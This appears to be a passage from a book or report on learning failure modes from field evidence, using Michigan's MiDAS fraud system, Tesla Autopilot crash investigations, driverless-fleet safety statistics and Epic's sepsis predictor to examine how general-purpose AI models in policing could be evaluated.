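In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to detect people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The system could find a discrepancy, question the claimant, decide that fraud had occurred and start collecting money without human involvement. Although MiDAS ran on fixed decision rules and a federal court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", it shows what can happen when an organisation automates fraud detection without the loop that banks rely on.

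One of its rules averaged a person's earnings over a quarter, as the court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the remaining seven weeks. The rule would spread the $6,000 over all 13 weeks, or about $460 a week, so the person would appear to have hidden earnings in each of the seven weeks without work.

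The system then sent a questionnaire. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper, and failing to answer led automatically to a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to determine intent. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered a questionnaire posted to her online account, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

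Many people had little chance to answer. Teddy Broe told the agency that he had missed its messages because he stopped checking his online account when his benefits ended. Others did send information, but Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that staff scanned claimants' faxed documents into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read.

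The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

| How the agency reached its original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
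| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages amount to about 44,000 reversed findings, or 70% of the total. The better-known 93% error rate comes from an earlier stage of the review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had by then reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings. In most cases reversed in the final review, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been much better at finding overpayments than at identifying fraud, the accusation that carried the penalty.

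The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator does not prove that human review halved the errors, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Staff could also apply the same decision rules as the computer, and their review would then add little protection if those rules were faulty.

By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 findings from the group with staff involvement. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons. Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of the reversals. In another 15%, staff contacted the claimant and got new information, and in 7.5% the agency already had information that had arrived after its decision. The list records a few failure modes, but the agency compiled it almost two years after it had stopped the automatic findings.

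The agency could have learned this much sooner. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a reviewer who checked five at random would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding no errors. The agency would have needed only someone assigned to check a few cases properly, not extensive use of the system or sophisticated statistics.

Even without such checks, the agency received warnings. In April 2014 a judge dismissed a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. Kester had correctly reported quitting his job, and the agency's representative conceded that he had committed no fraud. The automatic findings continued for another 15 months. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. The later review showed that most of the computer's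 findings against people who had not appealed were also wrong, though officials might have dismissed the 8% figure at the time because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

The main differences from the card-payment loop were these:

| Step in the loop | Card payments | Michigan, 2013 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A reason to investigate | The start of a process that could end in a penalty without an investigation |
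| Customer's reply | Confirms or denies the fraud | Silence counted as fraud |
| Confirmed label | Engineers use it to retrain the detector | Judges' reversals did not stop the automatic findings |
| Cost of a false alarm | The bank spends time and may lose a customer | The claimant owed penalties, which went into a state fund |

The last difference gave the agency less reason to look for errors. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund, which included penalties and interest from people accused of fraud, grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The growth does not show that officials knowingly kept a faulty system to raise money. A bank that wrongly blocks thousands of cards will hear from customers it wants to keep, but unemployed people could not take their claims to another agency.

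CSG, a consulting company, had also recommended that the system only suggest decisions and that an examiner review them, but the agency did not follow this sound advice. Some of CSG's other advice was less cautious. It recommended spreading earnings over time when employers and claimants did not provide credible information, and it wanted the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud.

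Correcting the errors through the courts took much longer than making them. Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 soon after the agency issued it in December 2014. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, and accepted only in September that he had done nothing wrong and voided its findings. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed him and others to seek damages from the state. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. In the separate federal case that Cahoo had joined, an appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors in 2023.

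Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer has identified. MiDAS stayed in use, and the pandemic exposed a different weakness. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that nobody had programmed the system to handle many kinds of fraud specific to claims under the CARES Act, the federal relief law of 2020. For example, if someone submitted false documents to qualify for the new pandemic benefits, the agency could not use MiDAS to make a fraud finding or impose the penalty.

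## The field record of driver assistance

Makers of driver assistance rely on the driver to correct the system's mistakes, because a car approaching a stopped truck has only a few seconds to respond, whereas a bank can hold a doubtful payment while an investigator phones the customer. This makes the driver's attention part of the safety design. The worst crashes have usually happened when the sensors had a blind spot and the driver was not watching the road.

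### What the systems do and where they fail

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. Lane keeping steers the car between the lane markings. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent. The engineering body SAE defines Level 2 automation as a system that steers and controls speed together while the driver must supervise it throughout. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. An automated driving system does all the driving within its operational design domain.

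Many early systems relied on radar, which measures how fast an object is approaching. A stopped car approaches at the same speed as a bridge, a road sign or a manhole cover, and early radars were poor at telling which of these lay in the car's path. So engineers made the software ignore many objects that the radar had never detected moving. This prevented much needless braking, but adaptive cruise control could then drive into a stationary vehicle, especially when the car in front changed lanes and revealed it at the last moment.

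Needless braking is a failure mode too, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Real emergencies, like card fraud, are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them. Adding a camera helps, but glare, fog and darkness affect cameras more than radar.

Combining the sensors does not remove the trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of real obstacles and falsely detect one in 1% of scenes (invented figures). If their errors are independent and the car brakes only when both detect something, false alarms fall to one in 10,000 scenes, but missed obstacles rise to 19%.

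### Crossing traffic and the Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the highway in front of it. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, found no sign in the car's data that it had detected the truck (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017).

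Tesla had designed the emergency braking for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for crossing traffic. With adaptive cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object it could not classify, but only if both camera and radar detected it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, asked several other companies about their emergency braking. None said it had designed the systems in its cars up to the 2016 model year to brake for crossing traffic.

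Tesla dealt with the gap mainly through the owner's manual, which said that the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads. Vehicles rarely cross limited-access roads because drivers enter and leave them by ramps. This was one of many instructions in the manual, whose ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and 4 cautions. The car could look up what kind of road it was on, but Tesla did not use this to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. The highway at Williston had junctions, and the software would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there.

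NHTSA then tested a Model S and a Mercedes-Benz C300 on a track. The Tesla's emergency braking avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path or turning left in front of it. The agency found no defect in the Tesla's crash-avoidance systems, even though its tests had confirmed this weakness.

The car's data also showed that Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes, each of which he could clear by briefly touching the wheel. The NTSB calculated that he had about ten seconds to respond to the danger, but he neither braked nor steered. The agency called steering-wheel pressure a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

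In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time before the first warning to two or three minutes at speeds above 45 mph, and made Autopilot's steering unavailable for up to an hour after three warnings. At 74 mph a car covers about two and a half miles in two minutes. A United Nations regulation then about to take effect called for a warning after 15 seconds, or about a third of a mile at that speed.

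Drivers could switch on Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect driver inattention. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that carmakers had done so.

### The same crash in Delray Beach

On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph in Delray Beach, Florida, when a truck pulled out of a private driveway and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. The driver of the Tesla did not brake or swerve. The car went under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died.

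NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* blames the truck driver for failing to give way and the car driver for relying too much on automation, as the agency had for the Williston crash. It says Tesla contributed by failing to limit where people could use the system, and NHTSA by failing to develop the checking method. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) calls the two crashes remarkably similar. It also reports that board members had complained a month earlier, at a hearing on another fatal crash, that Tesla had ignored their recommendations and NHTSA had not acted on them.

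Limits on use might not have saved the second driver, who could have missed the truck even while steering for himself. But they would have required him to steer, which would have given him more reason to watch the road. The catalogue entry was practically complete by the time of this crash, since investigators had published the trigger, the mechanism, the consequence and a countermeasure eighteen months earlier. The NTSB had no power to impose the countermeasure. The regulator could have imposed it but didn't, and the company didn't adopt it.

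Two years later, NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) still listed driver monitoring, NHTSA's enforcement and limits on operating conditions among eight basic safety issues.

### How ISO 21448 organises the search

NHTSA found no defect at Williston because nothing had broken. The older safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, so it does not address a sensor system that works as its maker intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers what Salako and Muhammad call functional insufficiencies, where a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It applies to emergency braking and automated driving, and requires safety work to continue after the cars are on the road.

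The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a car in steady motorway traffic | A truck crossing the road ahead |
| Unknown | An odd-shaped trailer that nobody has tested but the car would avoid | A combination of light, road and traffic that nobody has thought of and the car would misjudge |

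Engineers start by analysing the design for scenarios that might make the system fail, such as low sun behind a pale trailer. They test these scenarios, and when one proves unsafe they improve the sensors or software, restrict where the system can operate, or give the driver a better warning. They look for unknown scenarios through simulation, long test drives and reports from cars in use. The goal is to reduce both known and unknown unsafe scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

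A simple formula shows what discovery achieves by itself. If scenario $i$ occurs $p_i$ times per mile and causes harm with probability $h_i$, the expected number of harmful events per mile is

$$R = \sum_{\text{known unsafe}} p_i h_i + \sum_{\text{unknown unsafe}} p_i h_i$$

When someone discovers a dangerous scenario, its term moves from the second sum to the first, but the risk $R$ stays the same. $R$ falls only when someone makes the scenario rarer for cars using the system, which lowers $p_i$, or makes the car or driver better at handling it, which lowers $h_i$. Crossing traffic was already in the first sum before the Williston crash, because makers knew what they had designed their systems to detect. They learned mainly about the other half of the failure from the field record, namely that some drivers would ignore the manual and stop watching the road.

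### The Autopilot recall

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Fire engines and police cars often stop in a traffic lane, so they are a typical case of the stationary-vehicle failure. The investigation grew to cover driver attention more broadly. The agency later identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or other obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

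Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, more than seven years after the Williston crash. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when people used the steering function away from controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not restrict the function to those highways. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked, because updated cars had also crashed and drivers could reverse part of the update.

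Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving, which handles junctions and city streets under the driver's supervision, and this wider range of tasks brought new kinds of failure. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars in October 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The agency was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. A year earlier it had opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. Motorways have no traffic lights, so Tesla could not have learned much about red-light violations from motorway use.

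Old failure modes have also reappeared at a newer company. Comma.ai sells a device that owners fit to an existing car to run driver-assistance software called openpilot. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026 after five cars using openpilot hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. One hit an emergency vehicle stopped on a highway in Louisiana. Openpilot relies largely on camera images, so the cause may differ from the radar filtering of earlier systems. But this kind of crash had been publicly known for years, and a new maker could have tested for it before selling anything.

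### Crash reports without miles

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and automated driving systems. The requirement applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, because a system may disengage just before impact. A company must report an alleged crash even if it has not verified the allegation.

NHTSA has changed its crash-reporting rules several times. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a new five-day deadline for less serious crashes and a revised definition of when a system counts as "engaged". A further amendment took effect in June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, including those with a death, a hospital visit,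 an airbag deployment or an injured pedestrian or cyclist. If a crash has none of these outcomes but a car needs towing, companies must report it for an automated driving system but not for driver assistance. They also don't have to report damage of up to $1,000 to an automated vehicle that another car has struck.

These reports work as an early warning. Along with a consumer complaint and enquiries to police, they helped NHTSA find the openpilot crashes. But the reports can't be used to tell which system is safest, because companies do not have to report how far people drove with each system switched on. Suppose one maker reports 200 crashes and another reports 40. If drivers used the first system for two billion miles and the second for 100 million, the first had one crash per ten million miles and the second had four (all figures invented).

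NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2 systems, although far more cars have Level 2. Companies must report many more minor crashes for automated vehicles, which also tend to record crashes in more detail. Companies that rely on customers to tell them about crashes will miss some. Even Tesla, whose cars send data automatically, reported only some of its crashes to NHTSA. The agency explained in 2024 that Tesla received such data mainly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police.

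Mileage alone would not make the comparison fair either. People use many Level 2 systems mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system could seem safer than human drivers without making any road safer. Engineers would need mileage and crash counts for each type of road, just as they need a usage profile to interpret a speech recogniser's error rate.

The NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA collect mileage data. In 2026 NHTSA declined, saying that the reporting system was not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that it could request mileage during an investigation. It also declined to require reports of near misses. The federal record therefore does not include cases where a driver brakes in time for a fire engine that the car has not detected, although these reveal the same weakness as a fatal crash.

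Outsiders can learn still less, because the published files leave out information that companies claim is confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports on new entries for deaths in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on, and notes that redactions limit what the public can learn from them. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash and disagree about the details.

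### Rules in late 2026

A US rule requires automatic emergency braking systems to work at up to 90 mph and to avoid vehicles ahead and pedestrians in a series of tests. In November 2026 the government proposed delaying the deadline for large makers from 2029 to 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, tests of 2025 models showed that they still struggled at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking. The tests, which every new car must pass, draw on years of experience with rear-end and pedestrian crashes, but the vehicle tests involve only a vehicle ahead in the same lane. A car could pass them all and still fail to brake for a truck crossing the road, as happened in the 2016 Williston crash.

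Federal rules for automated driving systems are at an earlier stage. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule under which NHTSA would define the skills such a system needs and test them in a repeatable way. NHTSA also plans to make the crash-reporting order a permanent regulation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

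Many other countries follow United Nations vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves a type of car before anyone can sell it. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed. Makers must monitor these systems in use and report safety problems to the authority that approved them, so the authority can check whether its original judgement was right. The United States does not take part in this system, and American makers certify their own vehicles.

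### How many miles would prove a car safe?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free tests of reactor software. If $p$ is the human death rate per mile, the number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence is

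$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years. If one person died along the way, the same method would require about 435 million miles in total.

The calculation ignores what engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) repeats it with conservative Bayesian inference, which takes prior confidence into account. Assessors who start out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers need only 69 million miles without a death, while assessors who start out 10% confident need 476 million.

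The difference comes from the starting odds. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Assessors who start at 9 to 1 (90%) need the clean miles to roughly double their odds, while those who start at 1 to 9 (10%) need the miles to multiply them by 171. The least favourable alternative is a car only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because it is the hardest to tell apart from a safe one. If the 90% starting belief were false, the smaller figure would be dangerously low, so that belief needs its own evidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify thoroughly.

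All these figures assume that the car stays the same, but makers keep updating their cars. A fatal crash would probably lead to a redesign, which might make the earlier miles less relevant just when people most wanted to use them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats thoroughly retraining a component or moving to another country as changing the failure rate.

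Some companies published a quicker measure, the number of times a human test driver had to take over. Zhao and Robu's group found that statistical models could help forecast these takeovers in 51 months of data from Waymo, the self-driving company that began at Google. But they warned against using the number to measure safety. A company could lower it by discouraging drivers from taking over, and drivers who come to trust a car may be slower to step in when they should.

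### From one city to another

Driverless fleets have since driven enough miles for researchers to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same places, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo supplied the mileage, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the federal reports, though the company was assessing its own cars.

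Deaths are much rarer than injuries. At the rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 54% chance of causing none. The injury results are good evidence that the cars are safer overall, but they don't establish how often the cars kill people.

A combined figure also cannot show how well the cars perform in a city they have just entered, because Phoenix and San Francisco supplied most of the miles. A fleet's first million miles in a new city reveal little about fatal crashes, because even a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about a 90% chance of completing them without a death. The company has to rely on less serious failures to find out what has changed.

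American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus displays its flashing lights and stop sign. Waymo began carrying passengers in Austin in March 2025. That autumn, the city's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Five of them came in November, after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. A similar incident in Atlanta had already led to a federal investigation. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles.

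Austin's school buses had cameras that recorded passing cars, so the same failure may have gone unnoticed in other cities despite tens of millions of miles of driving there. Its appearance in Austin does not necessarily mean that experience in older cities had failed to carry over. The failure also occurred in Atlanta, which suggests that the fault lay in software that all the cities shared. If so, a correction that worked could protect children in every city at once.

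Interference with emergency vehicles is a similar problem across the industry. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies in July to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference. When several fleets share a failure mode, one company's experience could help the others, but only if they learn enough detail to test their own cars for it.

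Other failures depend on local rules and timetables. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the special speed limits that apply near schools at certain hours (NHTSA, 2026). The evidence was three videos, with no reported crashes. Taxis could drive past a school all summer without revealing such a failure to their maker, because the special limit would not apply until term began.

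## Arguments that generality prevents such knowledge, and the replies

Relins and Birks argue that nobody can say how often general-purpose models get things wrong in most of the work people give them, because that work has no rule to check against. A car that speeds past a school, by contrast, breaks a rule that anyone can look up. They write about policing, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or leave a child in danger. Supporters want police to use the models to draft reports, sort incoming calls and summarise intelligence.

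### The argument from policing

The argument starts from the premise that building a narrow tool requires much of the work that a safety assessment needs, even if the team has no interest in safety. For example, a team that wants to predict reoffending has to decide what counts as reoffending and collect past cases with known outcomes. It can then calculate an error rate and compare it between ethnic or age groups.

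One team's findings also help others. Researchers have tested many systems for predicting reoffending, mapping crime and recognising faces, so a police force that buys one can read about the usual weaknesses of that type. Narrow tools are also slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough of them for regulators and auditors to keep up.

Relins and Birks argue that a general-purpose model removes all of this, because a force can give it a new task without defining a right answer or collecting examples. Without a settled standard of success, a force can learn little about one use from the results of another. Researchers know that models invent facts and absorb prejudice from their training data, but a force cannot tell from these broad categories which details a model will get wrong in a report of domestic violence. Even an automatic check may not show whether a model's output is usable.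 Relins and Birks cite tests by Rein (2025) in which computer code that passed its checks was often still unfit for use.

They also reject the two most common safeguards, expert evaluation and human review. They argue that expert evaluation requires people who have already solved these problems in practice, and they think no such people exist. They also argue that a reviewer can find the errors in an analysis only by working out the correct one, so the model saves no time.

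The objection to review is overstated. A police force could have people redo a few hundred summaries a year to measure the error rate, and still save time on the thousands they did not check. People can also check work without redoing it, as the transcriptionists in Zhou's study of medical dictation did when they corrected a draft while listening to the recording. But the doctors in that study were a weaker check, and busy police officers might be too.

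Relins and Birks recommend that public bodies choose a narrow tool wherever one is feasible, and record their reasons when it is not. They want police to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them on particular police tasks and have published enough results. An independent body would decide when the evidence was sufficient and could suspend a model already in use.

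### Epic's sepsis predictor

The case for narrow tools assumes that defining a task leads people to find its failures. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it, researchers at the University of Michigan compared its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. The American heart and lung research institute NHLBI reports that sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays and that the tool missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts on 18% of patients, and only about one alert in eight was correct. The tool caught 33% of the sepsis cases, while alerts on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18%.

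*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* appeared in 2021, three years after the tool's release. It reports an area under the curve of 0.63, where random scoring would give 0.5. The area under the curve is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it.

Epic had defined the task for its sepsis prediction tool and measured the results, but against a questionable target. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic had analysed its data correctly but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about when the illness begins. The tool also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a doctor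 may order antibiotics because of sepsis. The tool was therefore partly predicting something the doctor already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the tool identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

The makers of a narrow tool must choose a target, but they can choose a bad one, and hundreds of buyers can then end up with the same flawed tool. Narrowness did help the people who found the mistake, because they could pick a better definition of sepsis, apply it to tens of thousands of old records and count the misses. Nobody could do that for all the errors of a general-purpose model at once.

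The case also weakens the claim that findings carry over between deployments of the same task. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the tool again at four American health systems. The original version's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so a hospital that relied on the first Michigan result might have rejected a fairly good tool. The updated version did better everywhere, but the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital could not copy another's alarm threshold. That difference may partly reflect each system's adjustment of the new version to its own past patients.

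It could still learn something from elsewhere. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the tool did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital with many cancer patients would know from this to test the tool before trusting it.

Other narrow tools for the same job have done better. Johns Hopkins developed its sepsis system, TREWS, with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start, and a trial at several sites found fewer deaths from sepsis. The two tools differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to one cause, but they are equally narrow, so narrowness cannot explain the difference in results.

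### More use, shared repairs and shared failures

General-purpose models have a large advantage because they get much more use. Suppose, using invented figures, that a failure occurs once in 100,000 summaries. A police force that produces 200 summaries a day would see it about once every 500 days and might take it for a fluke. If a provider's customers together produced ten million summaries a day, about 100 would contain the failure. The provider could then correct the model once, and every force would benefit.

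But someone has to recognise those 100 cases as failures, and an officer who knows the incident is best placed to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that much learning about AI will have to happen separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation, because organisations leave much of what they know unwritten and privacy rules limit what they can share. A police report about a child is highly sensitive, so a force might describe the type of failure without sending the report, but engineers would then find it harder to reproduce the problem. Pooling therefore works better for failures that anyone can recognise from the output alone than for those that depend on local facts.

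A shared repair can also do harm. A change that helps lawyers might make the model worse at police summaries, and a mistake in the change would reach every customer at the same time. A police force using the model might not learn that anything had changed. Experiments are needed to establish how often repairs have such side effects.

How useful pooled experience is depends on how many failure modes the tasks share, and even a few faults specific to each task can add up to most of the total. Relins and Birks accept that invention and bias occur in many tasks, but doubt that knowing this helps anyone with a particular one. One test of this doubt is whether the same countermeasure works in each task. Comparing every name, date and injury with the source document would catch inventions in a police summary, a medical summary or the minutes of a meeting, so invention is close to a single shared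 failure mode for tasks that have a source document. Omission is different because a reviewer has to know which facts matter, and a detective and a surgeon need different facts.

### Frequent replacement

Any change to a model's training can change its behaviour, so Relins and Birks hold that approval of one version "says nothing about its successors". If they are right, a new version also makes the catalogue of failure modes outdated.

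Bishop and Bloomfield's limit gives an idea of the cost. Suppose each version of a model has 100 faults that affect a certain task, all different from the last version's, and people use it for that task 10,000 times before the next version replaces it. Just before the replacement, the limit on the failure rate is

$$\frac{100}{e \times 10{,}000} \approx 0.004$$

and with the new version it rises again. Ten years of experience would not lower the limit any further, because only the uses since the last replacement count.

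Successive versions of a general-purpose model probably share many faults, so knowledge of one version's failures is unlikely to become entirely useless when the next version replaces it. An organisation can check which faults remain by running regression tests built from past failures on each new version before switching to it. These tests remain useful even when the old failure rates no longer apply. They cannot reveal new kinds of failure, so the organisation also has to check a fresh sample of ordinary work.

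Slow replacement also has a drawback, because tools with known faults stay in use. Epic's updated sepsis tool, released in 2022, beat the original on every measure at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after researchers had published its failures. A provider that runs a general-purpose model on its own computers can withdraw a faulty version for all users at once.

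### Whether a model can be safe by itself

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that only a whole system, including the people and procedures around a machine, can be safe or unsafe, not a model alone. Dobbe works in system safety, the branch of engineering that studies such systems. Better reliability does not guarantee safety, since a highly accurate facial recognition system can help a government persecute people. A system can also be safe even if some of its parts are unreliable. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews update them with measurements and train for sudden changes.

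Dobbe then applies what system safety engineers call the "curse of flexibility". Software has few of the limits that physical materials place on engineers, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should or should not do. On this view, a general-purpose model is the extreme case. Dobbe calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler models for many safety-critical jobs.

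The weather example suggests that if aviation can be safe with unreliable forecasts, a hospital or police force may be able to work safely with an unreliable general-purpose model. The French information line in Lannion did something similar on a small scale by asking confirmation questions. Dobbe's argument therefore rules out a general certificate of safety for a model, but not a catalogue of how the model fails in one procedure and what people do about it. Other industries already judge safety for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

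An earlier paper, Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), takes a similar view. It argues that general-purpose models have too many possible applications for anyone to assess their risk without an operating envelope, meaning a statement of where and how people will use the model. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from driving automation. For each intended use, the organisation would describe the application, the people involved, the ways data enters and leaves, the groups who might suffer discrimination, and the assets at risk, and then assess the risks of that use separately.

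Such a description narrows the search for failures but does not show how often they occur. In one of Khlaaf's illustrations, the assessor rates biased output as "occasional", a band from one case in 1,000 to one in ten. A force deciding whether to use a model would need a better estimate, which it would have to get from testing the model or using it.

Assessing each use separately also takes time, while creating a new use only requires writing an instruction. If staff invent uses faster than assessors can examine them, most uses will go unassessed. An organisation can prevent this by forbidding unassessed uses, if it can enforce the ban.

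### Finding hazards before they cause harm

Analysts can write some of the catalogue before any failures occur. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, helps them find ways a system can become dangerous even if every part works as designed. They list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each process, and work out how each decision or command could be unsafe and what could cause that.

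Suppose a supervisor reads a model's summary of an incident and decides whether to refer a child to social services. STPA asks about four kinds of unsafe decision:

| Kind of unsafe decision | Example | Possible cause in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | The supervisor does not refer a child at risk | It left out the child |
| Someone acts wrongly | The supervisor refers a family without good reason | It invented an injury |
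| Someone acts at the wrong time | The supervisor gets to an urgent case last | It put the threat in the final line |
| Someone acts for too long or too briefly | Officers stop visiting after a week | It merged two incidents into one |

Analysts can fill in this table before anyone uses the model and without knowing how it works. They can also plan countermeasures, such as a rule that the supervisor must read the full report whenever a child lives at the address.

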